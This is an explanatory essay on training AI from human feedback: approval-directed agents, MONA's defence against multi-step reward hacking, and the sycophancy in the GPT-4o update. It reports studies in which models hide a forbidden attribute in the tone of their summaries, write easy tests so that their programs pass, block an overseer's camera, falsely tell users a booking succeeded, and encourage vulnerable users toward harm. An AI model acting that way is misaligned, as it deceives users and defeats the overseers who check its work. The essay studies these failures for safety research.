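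The result also applies to trainers, because pressing a key is behaviour. If the dog's trainer praises every step forward and scolds every step back, the trainer may want the dog in the house, or may want it outside and have confused the two keys. In Advise, the designer chooses between these explanations by setting C, the probability that a label is correct. Three "right" labels imply that an action is almost certainly right if C is 0.8, but almost certainly wrong if C is 0.2. If labels are the agent's only information, more of them will not help it choose between these two values.

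An agent can avoid having to separate values from errors by predicting what the trainer would praise and doing that, but it will then reproduce the trainer's mistakes along with their values. The theorem does not rule out this approach, because it assumes that the agent can already predict behaviour perfectly. In the television example, an agent that perfectly predicted the customer's rating would still give the false answer.

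People can infer one another's values, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They think a small set of these assumptions, together with enough data, might let a machine infer people's values too.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests one candidate, resource rationality, which assumes that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. An agent could then treat a choice made after long thought as better evidence than a hasty one, and could recognise a failed plan as an attempt to reach a goal. This would rule out the hypothesis that a person wants the opposite of everything they pursue. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and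 thought them extremely difficult to apply in practice. Even if it works, resource rationality does not refute their theorem, because it is a normative assumption.

### A policy when the path is blocked

Suppose the dog has learned to step forward on every tile, and someone puts a fence between tiles 2 and 3. The only other way to the house is a side path the dog has never been on. Its policy is still "forward", so it walks into the fence. A dog that had a map and had learned that the aim was to enter the house could work out the detour.

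Cushman describes the same limitation in model-free learning. The stored values are not linked, so changing one does not change the others. The fence makes the step from tile 1 to tile 2 pointless too, but the value of that step stays high until further experience lowers it. Similarly, none of the myopic frogs in Knox and Stone's maze found another route when the researchers blocked the usual one.

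A trainer who is still watching an agent can correct its mistakes in new situations. This gives evaluative feedback an advantage over behavioural cloning, because the feedback concerns the states the agent itself reaches. Zhang and colleagues describe an imitation method called DAgger that has to go back to the demonstrator and ask what to do in those states. The learned policy is a poor record of what the trainer wants mainly after the trainer has stopped giving feedback.

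A goal can also be incomplete. If the dog has learned only the goal of getting into the house, it may take a detour through the garden. The trainer's scolding would have taught a policy to avoid the garden, but a designer who writes down a goal has to remember to include that requirement.

### Tasks that no reward function can express

A reward function is also limited in what it can record. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a person who would be satisfied with any of several policies, and ask whether some reward function gives all of them a higher return than every other policy. They study Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step.

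Their simplest example is an agent on a grid that may go left, right, up or down but must never change direction. No Markov reward can express this, because the reward for moving left from a cell has to be the same whether the agent has been going left all along or has just arrived from below.

A smaller example shows the contradiction in one line. An agent passes through two states and has the same two actions in each. It must use each action exactly once, in either order. Suppose that the first action earns w in the first state and y in the second, and that the second action earns x in the first state and z in the second. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that there is no discounting and that the agent visits both states once whatever it does. The acceptable policies earn w + z and x + y, and the unacceptable ones earn w + y and x + z. But

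(w + z) + (x + y) = (w + y) + (x + z)

so the two acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones.

Tasks that no reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, and under nearly every condition they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed with a reward. Rewards could capture fewer sets when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. When a suitable reward does exist, their algorithm can find it efficiently.

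They also prove that some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single reward function that works in all of them. This weakens the argument from the blocked path. People often prefer a reward function to a policy because they expect it to stay correct when the environment changes, but for some tasks it won't.

Even so, a single policy is not a better record of what people want. An agent that has learned to always go left is behaving acceptably, but its policy does not show that always going up would have been just as good. The agent will need that information if something later blocks the way left.

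The result also depends on what the state includes. If the state on the grid recorded the agent's first direction, a reward for continuing in that direction would be enough. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a reward function can express keeping a promise only if the state records that someone made one. They recommend formal languages such as temporal logic, which describe whole sequences of events and can express requirements like "never do this until that has happened". If the state leaves the promise out, a trainer who remembers it can still scold the agent for breaking it, but the agent can't learn to distinguish breaking a promise from doing the same thing when no promise was made.

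### Values that people construct

People who are asked to put a number on something partly make it up on the spot. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for ordinary goods. In other studies, the order of the questions changed how people described their own values, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one. A trainer's scores are probably no more stable, as the drift in scores from GUIDE's trainers suggests.

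Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, helpfulness or beauty. Preference is a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one thing is better than another, while a "thick" concept such as honesty also describes what makes an action good. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages: the person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs these evaluations against one another if they can, and then decides.

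Suppose a chatbot gives a blunt but accurate reply to a bad poem. A trainer judges the reply honest but not very kind, decides that honesty matters more here, and presses +1. The signal records the decision, but not the two evaluations or the reason for weighing them this way. Another trainer might press +1 because they enjoy bluntness. The two trainers would disagree about a blunt reply to a grieving widow, but the chatbot could not predict this from their feedback on the poem.

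Sometimes a person weighs two options and cannot rank them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom. This person may not prefer either country, and may not find them equally good either, since a slightly higher income in one would not settle the choice. A trainer in this position who has to pick one of two keys will produce a ranking that did not exist before. An agent that treats this ranking as an observation will be more certain about the trainer's values than the trainer is.

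*Full-Stack Alignment (2025)* adds that preferences mix values with other influences, such as addiction, and don't record why a person has them. It proposes "thick models of value" to represent these reasons, but acknowledges that such models are mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

Most AI alignment research has not taken up these criticisms. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 widely cited papers published up to 2024. They report that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 53% treated values as static. The last figure is weak evidence because the readers agreed on that question only 51% of the time, compared with about 86% on whether a paper relied on preferences. All the papers cited at least one of four influential works on training from human feedback or on language assistants,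 so the sample may overstate how often the field as a whole relies on preferences.

Judging actions can also change the standards people judge by. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave people 13 realistic dilemmas in which following a moral rule conflicted with what seemed to be the greater good. After each choice, participants read the outcome. For one group, breaking the rule always turned out well, and the share who broke it rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last. For the other group, following the rule always turned out well, and the share who broke it fell from 55.7% to 44.3%.

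The effect carried over to real donations. Some participants also applied what they had learned to another experiment that they thought different researchers were running. The four experiments included 2,328 people, and the researchers varied the dilemmas so that participants could not learn to always act or always do nothing. But the participants were making their own choices, and watching an agent's choices might affect people less.

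This complicates showing trainers the outcome of an action before they give feedback. The outcome helps them judge the action, but may also teach them which kinds of action to approve of in future. That is desirable if the outcomes are realistic. If a simulator made broken promises look harmless, trainers might come to approve of breaking promises, even though the agent had done nothing to influence them. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors give the agent no reason to mislead, but their argument does not cover this risk.

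Feedback also creates values in the people who receive it, often deliberately. Ho and colleagues describe Allen, who comes to find short, clear sentences satisfying after his mentor praises him for writing them. If Allen later trains a chatbot to write clearly, his feedback will reflect a value that earlier feedback helped to form. The value is still his, so people's values are not false or arbitrary just because people construct them.

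Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on these standards. Evaluative feedback is compatible with this. A trainer's "right" could mean that an action meets the agreed standard, just as a teacher can mark an essay by a standard without reporting a personal preference. The trainer would still have to apply the standard correctly, and the agent's designer would have to know that the trainer was judging by it.

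## Agents built to do what their overseer would approve

If nobody can write down what people value, a designer might leave the values with the people and have the agent predict their judgement of each action. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed building "approval-directed agents" this way. For each available action a, the agent estimates the rating its overseer would give after considering the action at length. It then takes the action with the highest

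E[overseer's rating of a, after reflection]

Christiano contrasts an approval-directed agent with a goal-directed one, which chooses actions for the outcomes it expects. A goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed one plays the move its overseer would think best. The approval-directed agent relies on the overseer's foresight as well as their values, so it will pass over a winning move if the overseer would not understand why the move is good.

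TAMER chooses actions in a similar way, but it predicts which key a trainer will press within seconds. Christiano's agent predicts what the overseer would conclude about an action after, say, a few hours of thought. The overseer doesn't have to watch the action or ever rate it.

When an agent is uncertain, its choice can depend on how the overseer uses the rating scale. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, but expects its overseer to know whether it will. If the overseer always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. An agent that, like Advise, treats feedback as a label on the right action would make the same mistake. With a finer scale, where a safe crossing gets 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, the expected rating for crossing is still 0.99, but the agent takes the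 detour because its rating is higher.

Christiano later described a version that a developer could train with existing methods. The agent usually acts without review, but at random times it first describes its intended action to the overseer, who scores the action from −1 to 1 with the help of AI assistants. Training adjusts the agent to choose the action that the overseer would score highest if they reviewed it. Training treats each choice separately, so an action earns no extra reward for making later reviews more favourable.

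### Why rate actions instead of outcomes

To give a powerful agent a goal, someone has to judge how good entire futures would be, including futures that nobody alive would understand. Rating an action is much easier. If an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, the overseer can rate the choice by working out which box is more likely to contain it given what the agent knows, without knowing which one does.

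Christiano also expects mistakes to do less harm. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because its designers would otherwise change the goal. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, an approval-directed agent will merely act carelessly, and somebody will probably notice. The overseer can also decide how to handle new situations as they arise, and can approve changes to the agent's design or even a new overseer.

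The same reasoning applies to switching the agent off. An agent whose goal is to serve its users may conclude that it would serve them better by continuing to run. An approval-directed agent predicts that its overseer would disapprove of ignoring the instruction, so it shuts down without needing a separate rule about obedience. Similarly, an agent could learn a great deal about its user's preferences by taking the user's brain apart, but it would not need much insight into people to predict that the user would disapprove.

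### Short-term preferences

Christiano uses the term "act-based agents" for approval-directed agents and two related designs. Imitation learners do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners do what the user would prefer them to do. All three serve the user's short-term instrumental preferences, which concern what to do next as a means to something else.

Christiano concedes that it is unclear where preferences stop being narrow. Someone watching a chess program may want it to castle, to keep its bishop, to win the game, to bring their research team respect, and in the end to help them live a fulfilling life. He also concedes that it is unclear which difference between the two ends of this list makes an agent safer.

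The argument for the safety of act-based agents is that even a rough model of people is enough to rule out the worst actions. Killing the user, for example, is something the user would not do, approve of or want. An agent that is approximately right about its user will still tend to ask what to do and avoid manipulation, and the user can then correct its remaining errors. Christiano compares the right behaviour to the bottom of a wide crater, which an agent will reach from any starting point inside it.

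Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, objected to this optimism. He argued that an agent that learns to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, get "utility" slightly wrong, and so predict that they would approve of an action that kills them. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction, and that the dispute is about how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain. He acknowledged that the prediction might seem so absurd to us partly because we are humans predicting other humans.

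### Searching for the highest rating

An agent that picks the top-rated action is still maximising its overseer's rating. One critic imagined a computer powerful enough to simulate the overseer reading a description of every possible action. Some description would affect the simulated overseer like brainwashing and so get the highest rating.

Christiano suggested that the agent search over single actions, not long sequences, which would give it fewer ways to mislead the overseer. He also pointed out that an action whose description would harm the overseer's judgement need not be dangerous to carry out. Such an action need not be useful either, however. His main answer was that the overseer should be more intelligent than the process that generates the actions, though he granted that even a simple process would find actions that the overseer misjudges if it searched for long enough.

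Yudkowsky argued that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, but an agent trained to maximise the person's approval would not be, because training favours whatever gets approval, including exploiting mistakes in the person's judgement. Christiano considered using imitation for this reason, but a machine may be able to do some tasks only in ways no person could, which leaves it nothing to imitate.

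### Goals inside the agent

Predicting approval may itself take planning. If an agent runs a calculation because it will help predict the overseer's rating, it is pursuing a goal internally. Christiano suggested making these internal decisions approval-directed too, so that the agent runs a calculation because the overseer would approve of running it. Such an agent would not look for flaws in the overseer's ratings, since the overseer would disapprove of the search. Not every step can be chosen this way, because checking whether the overseer approves of a step takes further steps. At some level the program follows its instructions, as a goal-directed program does. Christiano acknowledged that nobody yet had a theory of how a system made from approval-directed parts would behave as a whole.

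In 2020 the researcher Richard Ngo argued that rating actions one at a time does not make an agent think one action at a time. For any approval function M(s, a), there is a reward function under which the best action values are exactly M:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

The dog's trainer gives +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back. With γ = 0.9, the formula turns these into rewards of 0.1 for stepping forward to another tile, 1 for entering the house and −1.4 for stepping back. Stepping back and forth no longer earns a net reward, and a far-sighted dog walks straight into the house, just as a myopic dog does with the original signals. Since the two kinds of training favour the same behaviour, Ngo saw no reason why only one of them should produce an agent that plans ahead.

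Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that myopic training does not guarantee myopic thinking, but still thought it worthwhile because small errors in ratings are less dangerous than small errors in a reward function. Most long-term aims are easier to achieve with more resources and control, so a slightly wrong reward function can give an agent reason to seize control. With ratings, the overseer would have to approve of seizing control. Shah gave the example of an agent that learned to drive a racing boat in circles to collect points, which a person rating each action would not have approved of.

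Experiments with human trainers make this less certain. Many people in Ho and colleagues' garden-path study rewarded the dog for staying on the path even when it walked away from the house. People do not always disapprove when an agent goes in circles, though they may reliably disapprove of a catastrophe.

### Plans that the overseer cannot follow

Ngo also argued that rating actions in advance is too demanding for the overseer. The designers of AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, only had to recognise a win. Ngo thought the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to explain the value of each move before the program could learn it. Even an ordinary email is hard to rate before anyone has answered it. A reward-maximising agent can get 0 when it sends the email and a reward when the reply arrives, and its learning algorithm will credit that reward to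 sending the email.

Christiano's solution was iterated amplification. An overseer trains a weak agent, then uses many copies of it as assistants while training a slightly stronger one, and repeats the process. If it works, the overseer and assistants together always understand more than the agent they are training. Yudkowsky doubted it would work. He could not find a concrete setup in which all the parts worked at once, and he thought Christiano's answers to some objections made other difficulties worse.

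A capable overseer might also be easier to manipulate. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the overseer has to predict the later ones, and the propaganda in that prediction might sway them. If the overseer can't predict the text in enough detail to be swayed, they also can't reward good plans that depend on those details. Ngo's argument is strongest for long projects, such as writing a novel or building a rocket, where the overseer would have to see months ahead why the rocket needed a particular bolt.

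### Pride as an example of approval direction

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI systems safe, returned to the proposal in 2026. He regards iterated amplification as a dead end but thinks the idea of approval-directed agents may still be viable without it.

Byrnes builds on a comparison by the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that maximises the output of its utility function may edit the function to produce higher numbers. It will not do so if it evaluates the plan with its present function, which gives such edits a low score. Similarly, an agent that maximises a person's future approval may deceive or brainwash them. If it instead evaluates plans by the person's present judgement, it will reject the plan to brainwash them, because they object to it.

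In practice the person could not inspect every plan, since even a human considers several plans a second. The agent would need a learned substitute for the person's judgement, and that substitute might be wrong. It would also be limited by what the person knows, so an agent trying to invent new nanotechnology would soon have ideas that the substitute could not assess.

Byrnes adds a human example. Someone who admires an honest friend, and takes pride in being honest too, wants the friend's approval. They might be able to get it by tricking the friend into thinking them honest, but the plan feels bad as soon as they think of it, because they imagine what the friend would say about it now. Byrnes suggests that the brain has an innate reward for actions that admired people would approve of, and that this reward makes the friend's imagined reaction part of how the person evaluates plans.

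If so, general intelligence and approval direction can exist in the same mind. The example doesn't show that the mechanism is reliable, and Byrnes grants that such a person may sometimes go ahead with the trick anyway. One commenter asked what would correct the imagined judge if its approval stopped matching what was good. Byrnes offers no plan for building a safe AI system on this basis, and says it is unclear whether one exists.

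### Training on one step at a time

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shah, turned the idea of acting on foresighted approval into a training method that they could test. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

Their target is multi-step reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent gets a high reward for behaviour its designers would not want. A hack is multi-step if at least two of its steps are needed together and neither would be enough alone, as when an agent first disables a sensor and then does what the sensor was meant to detect. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it chooses each action to maximise

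r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

MONA replaces the second term, the value of the next state, with an overseer's judgement:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Suppose the dog is on tile 2, γ = 0.9, and entering the house gives a reward of 1. An overseer who expects the dog to walk straight in afterwards would give an approval of 0.9 for stepping forward and about 0.73 for stepping back. The immediate reward is 0 either way, so the dog steps forward because that has the higher approval. For each action, the sum of reward and approval equals the dog's action value, but the approval comes from the overseer's expectations rather than the dog's experience of later rewards.

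Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the two sources of foresight "foresight-via-reward" and "foresight-via-optimization" in *MONA*, their blog post about the method. MONA keeps only foresight-via-reward, so the agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

The paper also proves that MONA limits what an agent has an incentive to control. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, the quantity that training maximises. In ordinary reinforcement learning this includes every later state and reward, but under MONA it includes only the current state and the two current rewards. MONA training therefore gives the agent no reason to prepare a hack for later, even if the overseer could never detect one, though it does give the agent a reason to make its present action look better than it is.

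### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first two, the agent was a language model that took two steps per task, and both used the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether rewards from the second step also trained the first.

In the coding task, the model wrote ten test cases for a problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. This left room for a hack. If the problem was to tell whether a triangle had two equal sides, for example, the model could write ten correct tests with such triangles, and a program that always answered "True" would pass. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests of this kind. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers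 had held back. The MONA model got a lower measured reward and wrote better programs, although it too had tried easy tests during training. (The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer, so that it would have something to learn.)

The second task was to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. The model first summarised an application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored almost perfectly and hardly ever triggered the penalty, because it had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For two teachers with identical finances, it described the Welsh applicant's debts as very low compared with income, but warned that the English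 applicant had very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored roughly the 70% that was possible without using nationality, and the swap did not change its score.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone, so the penalty was not what made it hide its reasoning. The researchers suspect that the model's earlier training had made it reluctant to mention nationality at all.

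The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points for each step, and the task ended when a camera detected a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in only one box. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then push both in, but the MONA agent did not. Adding noise to the approval made the MONA agent less reliable. The researchers could often compensate by letting it plan a few steps ahead, and it still didn't learn to block the camera. The test doesn't show how to obtain good approval, because the researchers calculated the approval from an agent that already behaved as they wanted.

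### Approval without seeing the result

MONA's protection depends on the overseer not using the actual consequences of an action. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval of a summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it learned to steer the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the decisions.

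Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce approval, some safer than others. In the safest, the overseer approves only actions that would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, so the researchers generally favour having the overseer predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and so raise the approval for the hack. Running the agent's plan in a simulator is riskier still, and approval based on the full real outcome recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

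A myopic agent trained on live ratings, such as TAMER, has the same basic training rule as MONA when there is no separate immediate reward. Both rely on a person's foresight instead of adding up later feedback. They differ in what the person may see before giving feedback. People training Deep TAMER to bowl often waited to give feedback until the pins had fallen. Under MONA, feedback that depends on later results could bring back the incentive to arrange those results. In the discussion below Farquhar and colleagues' post, Shah recommended a compromise for computer-using agents, in which the overseer sees the immediate result of each action but nothing later. This would catch simple errors, such as clicking the wrong link, at little risk.

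For the same reason, MONA conflicts with the method of Liang and colleagues, who simulated what a customer would discover after a purchase and then asked for feedback. Their simulation exposes a single misleading answer, which MONA would not prevent. But Farquhar and colleagues argue that feedback given with hindsight makes multi-step hacks possible, and they would rather address single misleading answers by helping overseers judge better.

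### What it costs

Training with MONA discourages good plans that the overseer cannot understand, as well as bad ones. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because an overseer would not have approved of it.

The agent can still be more capable than its overseer in other ways. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals an expert's expected future reward, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward. It can do better because it picks the action with the highest action value under the expert's policy, which the expert may not always do. If the approval is instead based on an optimal policy, the agent's policy is also optimal. These results assume exact approval, which no human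 overseer can give.

Single-step hacks remain possible. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. They argue that overseers can catch such hacks more easily than multi-step ones if each step is small enough to judge. Multi-step hacks could still occur, because each step might happen to look good to the overseer, or the agent might have acquired long-term goals that its training did not reward.

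In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose reward hacking was still limited enough for people to detect and correct. They intended it for much more capable systems, whose hacks people might not notice. In the discussion of their post, they said the core team had moved on to other work and hoped others would test the method in more realistic settings.

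### Replacing the ideal overseer

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) asked where approval would come from. In the original release's results for neural network agents on this task, agents given ordinary training used the hack in 91.5% of episodes and showed the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and ideal approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. Using examples, one simple model estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, and another how likely it was to belong to the hack. The action's approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run the agent never used the hack, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

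This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to block the camera and score twice, and Heath notes that the learned signal may have been too poor to teach the agent anything. The best run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. With longer training, the agent might learn the task properly or discover the hack, but Heath's experiments were too short to tell which.

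## Agents that learn to influence their judge

A person's feedback on an action depends on how the action appears to them, so an agent can get better feedback either by acting better or by making its actions look better than they are. Training reinforces both behaviours, because they improve the feedback in the same way.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw and asks whether it will work. The chatbot can point out the flaw, which 60% of users approve of, or praise the plan, which 70% approve of. Approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0. As with the dog trained by COACH, a single number θ sets the probability of flattery, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). The average policy-gradient update is then

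change in θ = α × p(1 − p) × (0.7 − 0.6)

This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so on average each update makes flattery more likely. With α = 1 and p = 0.5, the first update adds 0.025 to θ and raises p to about 0.506. If training continues long enough, p approaches 1, the approval rate rises from 65% to 70%, and the share of correct answers falls from half to almost none. A developer who looked only at approval would think the chatbot had improved.

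Most of these users approve of the correct answer, but the chatbot still learns to stop giving it. Collecting more ratings would not help, because averaging removes random errors but not a consistent preference for the flattering answer.

A worse action can get better feedback for three reasons. The judge may not see what the agent did. The judge may see it but be unable to tell whether it was good. Or the action may change what the judge believes or wants before they give feedback. These causes can occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, showing the judge a full record of the agent's actions does not help if the judge cannot understand it.

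### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

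The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

A small change in the weight of a signal can reverse the direction of training. Suppose that a second reward scores the correct answer about the business plan 0.2 higher than the flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.1 higher. If the ratings have 60% of the total weight, the correct answer scores 0.02 higher overall (0.08 − 0.06). If they have 70%, the flattering answer scores 0.01 higher (0.07 − 0.06).

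OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they measure much the same thing as the new reward signal and were unlikely to show that users were approving of worse answers.

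This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. It does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data, because several things changed at once. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It has also said it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

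### How much people reward agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested the common explanation that people teach models to flatter because they prefer agreement. An AI model graded how far each answer agreed with the user in three datasets where people had chosen between answers.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less |
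|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% |

In the remaining comparisons, both answers agreed equally. The preferred answer often agreed with a user who was right, which is not sycophancy. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, but people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the simple explanation is too broad. However, the business-plan example shows that a modest preference can have a large effect if training continues long enough.

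In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed that training that changes a model only slightly makes it agree more with a user's false belief when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. To see how common this is, they used prompts in which a user asked a factual question and suggested or insisted on a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

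They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Training on preferences can therefore make a model more honest about some questions and less honest about others.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that people are more biased when they rate answers to their own prompts, because they may share the misconception in the prompt. If so, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be a worse signal than ratings from independent judges. Comparing the three datasets above doesn't test this, since they differ in many other ways.

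Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, using the penalty β in the RLHF objective. In the business-plan example, if the two answers start out equally likely, the best policy under this penalty has

odds of flattery = e^((0.7 − 0.6)/β)

The chatbot flatters 52% of the time with β = 1, 73% of the time with β = 0.1, and almost always with β = 0.01. The limit makes the increase in flattery smaller but never prevents it entirely. It also restricts good changes equally, because a correct answer with a ten-point lead in approval would gain no more than the flattering one does.

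A more selective remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing. In the example it is 0.1, which makes the two rewards equal, so the chatbot still flatters half the time, as it did before training. The method needs a reliable way to identify false beliefs and detect agreement with them. If the detector makes mistakes, training may teach the model to agree in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

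### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what could happen if a model learned directly from its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it with KTO on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models.

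In one setting, users asked the model for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who tried it would enjoy it and might rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to encourage the users and leave out the risks, which raised its ratings by changing what they did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic. Training on one step at a time, as in MONA, would remove the incentive to influence later ratings, but not the incentive to please the user now.

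In a third setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. The model learned to encourage them. When the researchers made only 2% of users respond this way, the model learned to encourage those users and behaved appropriately with the others. The model reads background information about each user before it answers, so it can learn a different response for each kind of user, and bad ratings from the other 98% may not correct how it responds to the 2%. The vulnerable users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result did not rely on that clue.

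Such behaviour may not show up in average scores. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ.

Williams and colleagues also tried filtering the training data by having another AI model remove harmful conversations. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety examples did not help much in the therapy task, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.

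The simulated users were designed to reward harmful behaviour, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such feedback, not how often real people give it. The problem in the booking task is more general, because any user's rating will miss errors that the user cannot see.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a similar case, in which an agent runs commands on a computer and the judge sees only a log file. An agent that hides its errors can make the judge overestimate its performance. If the judge is more suspicious, the agent may instead learn to produce long logs to prove that it succeeded, even though the judge would rather not read them.

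### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the work of models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long text, and the model's argument for it. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program, and could write and run their own tests.

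The researchers trained one question-answering model on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena preferences, and another on a reward learned from human judgements of answers and arguments like its own. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They instead rewarded the programming model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because their evaluators also tended to write a few simple tests.

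| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
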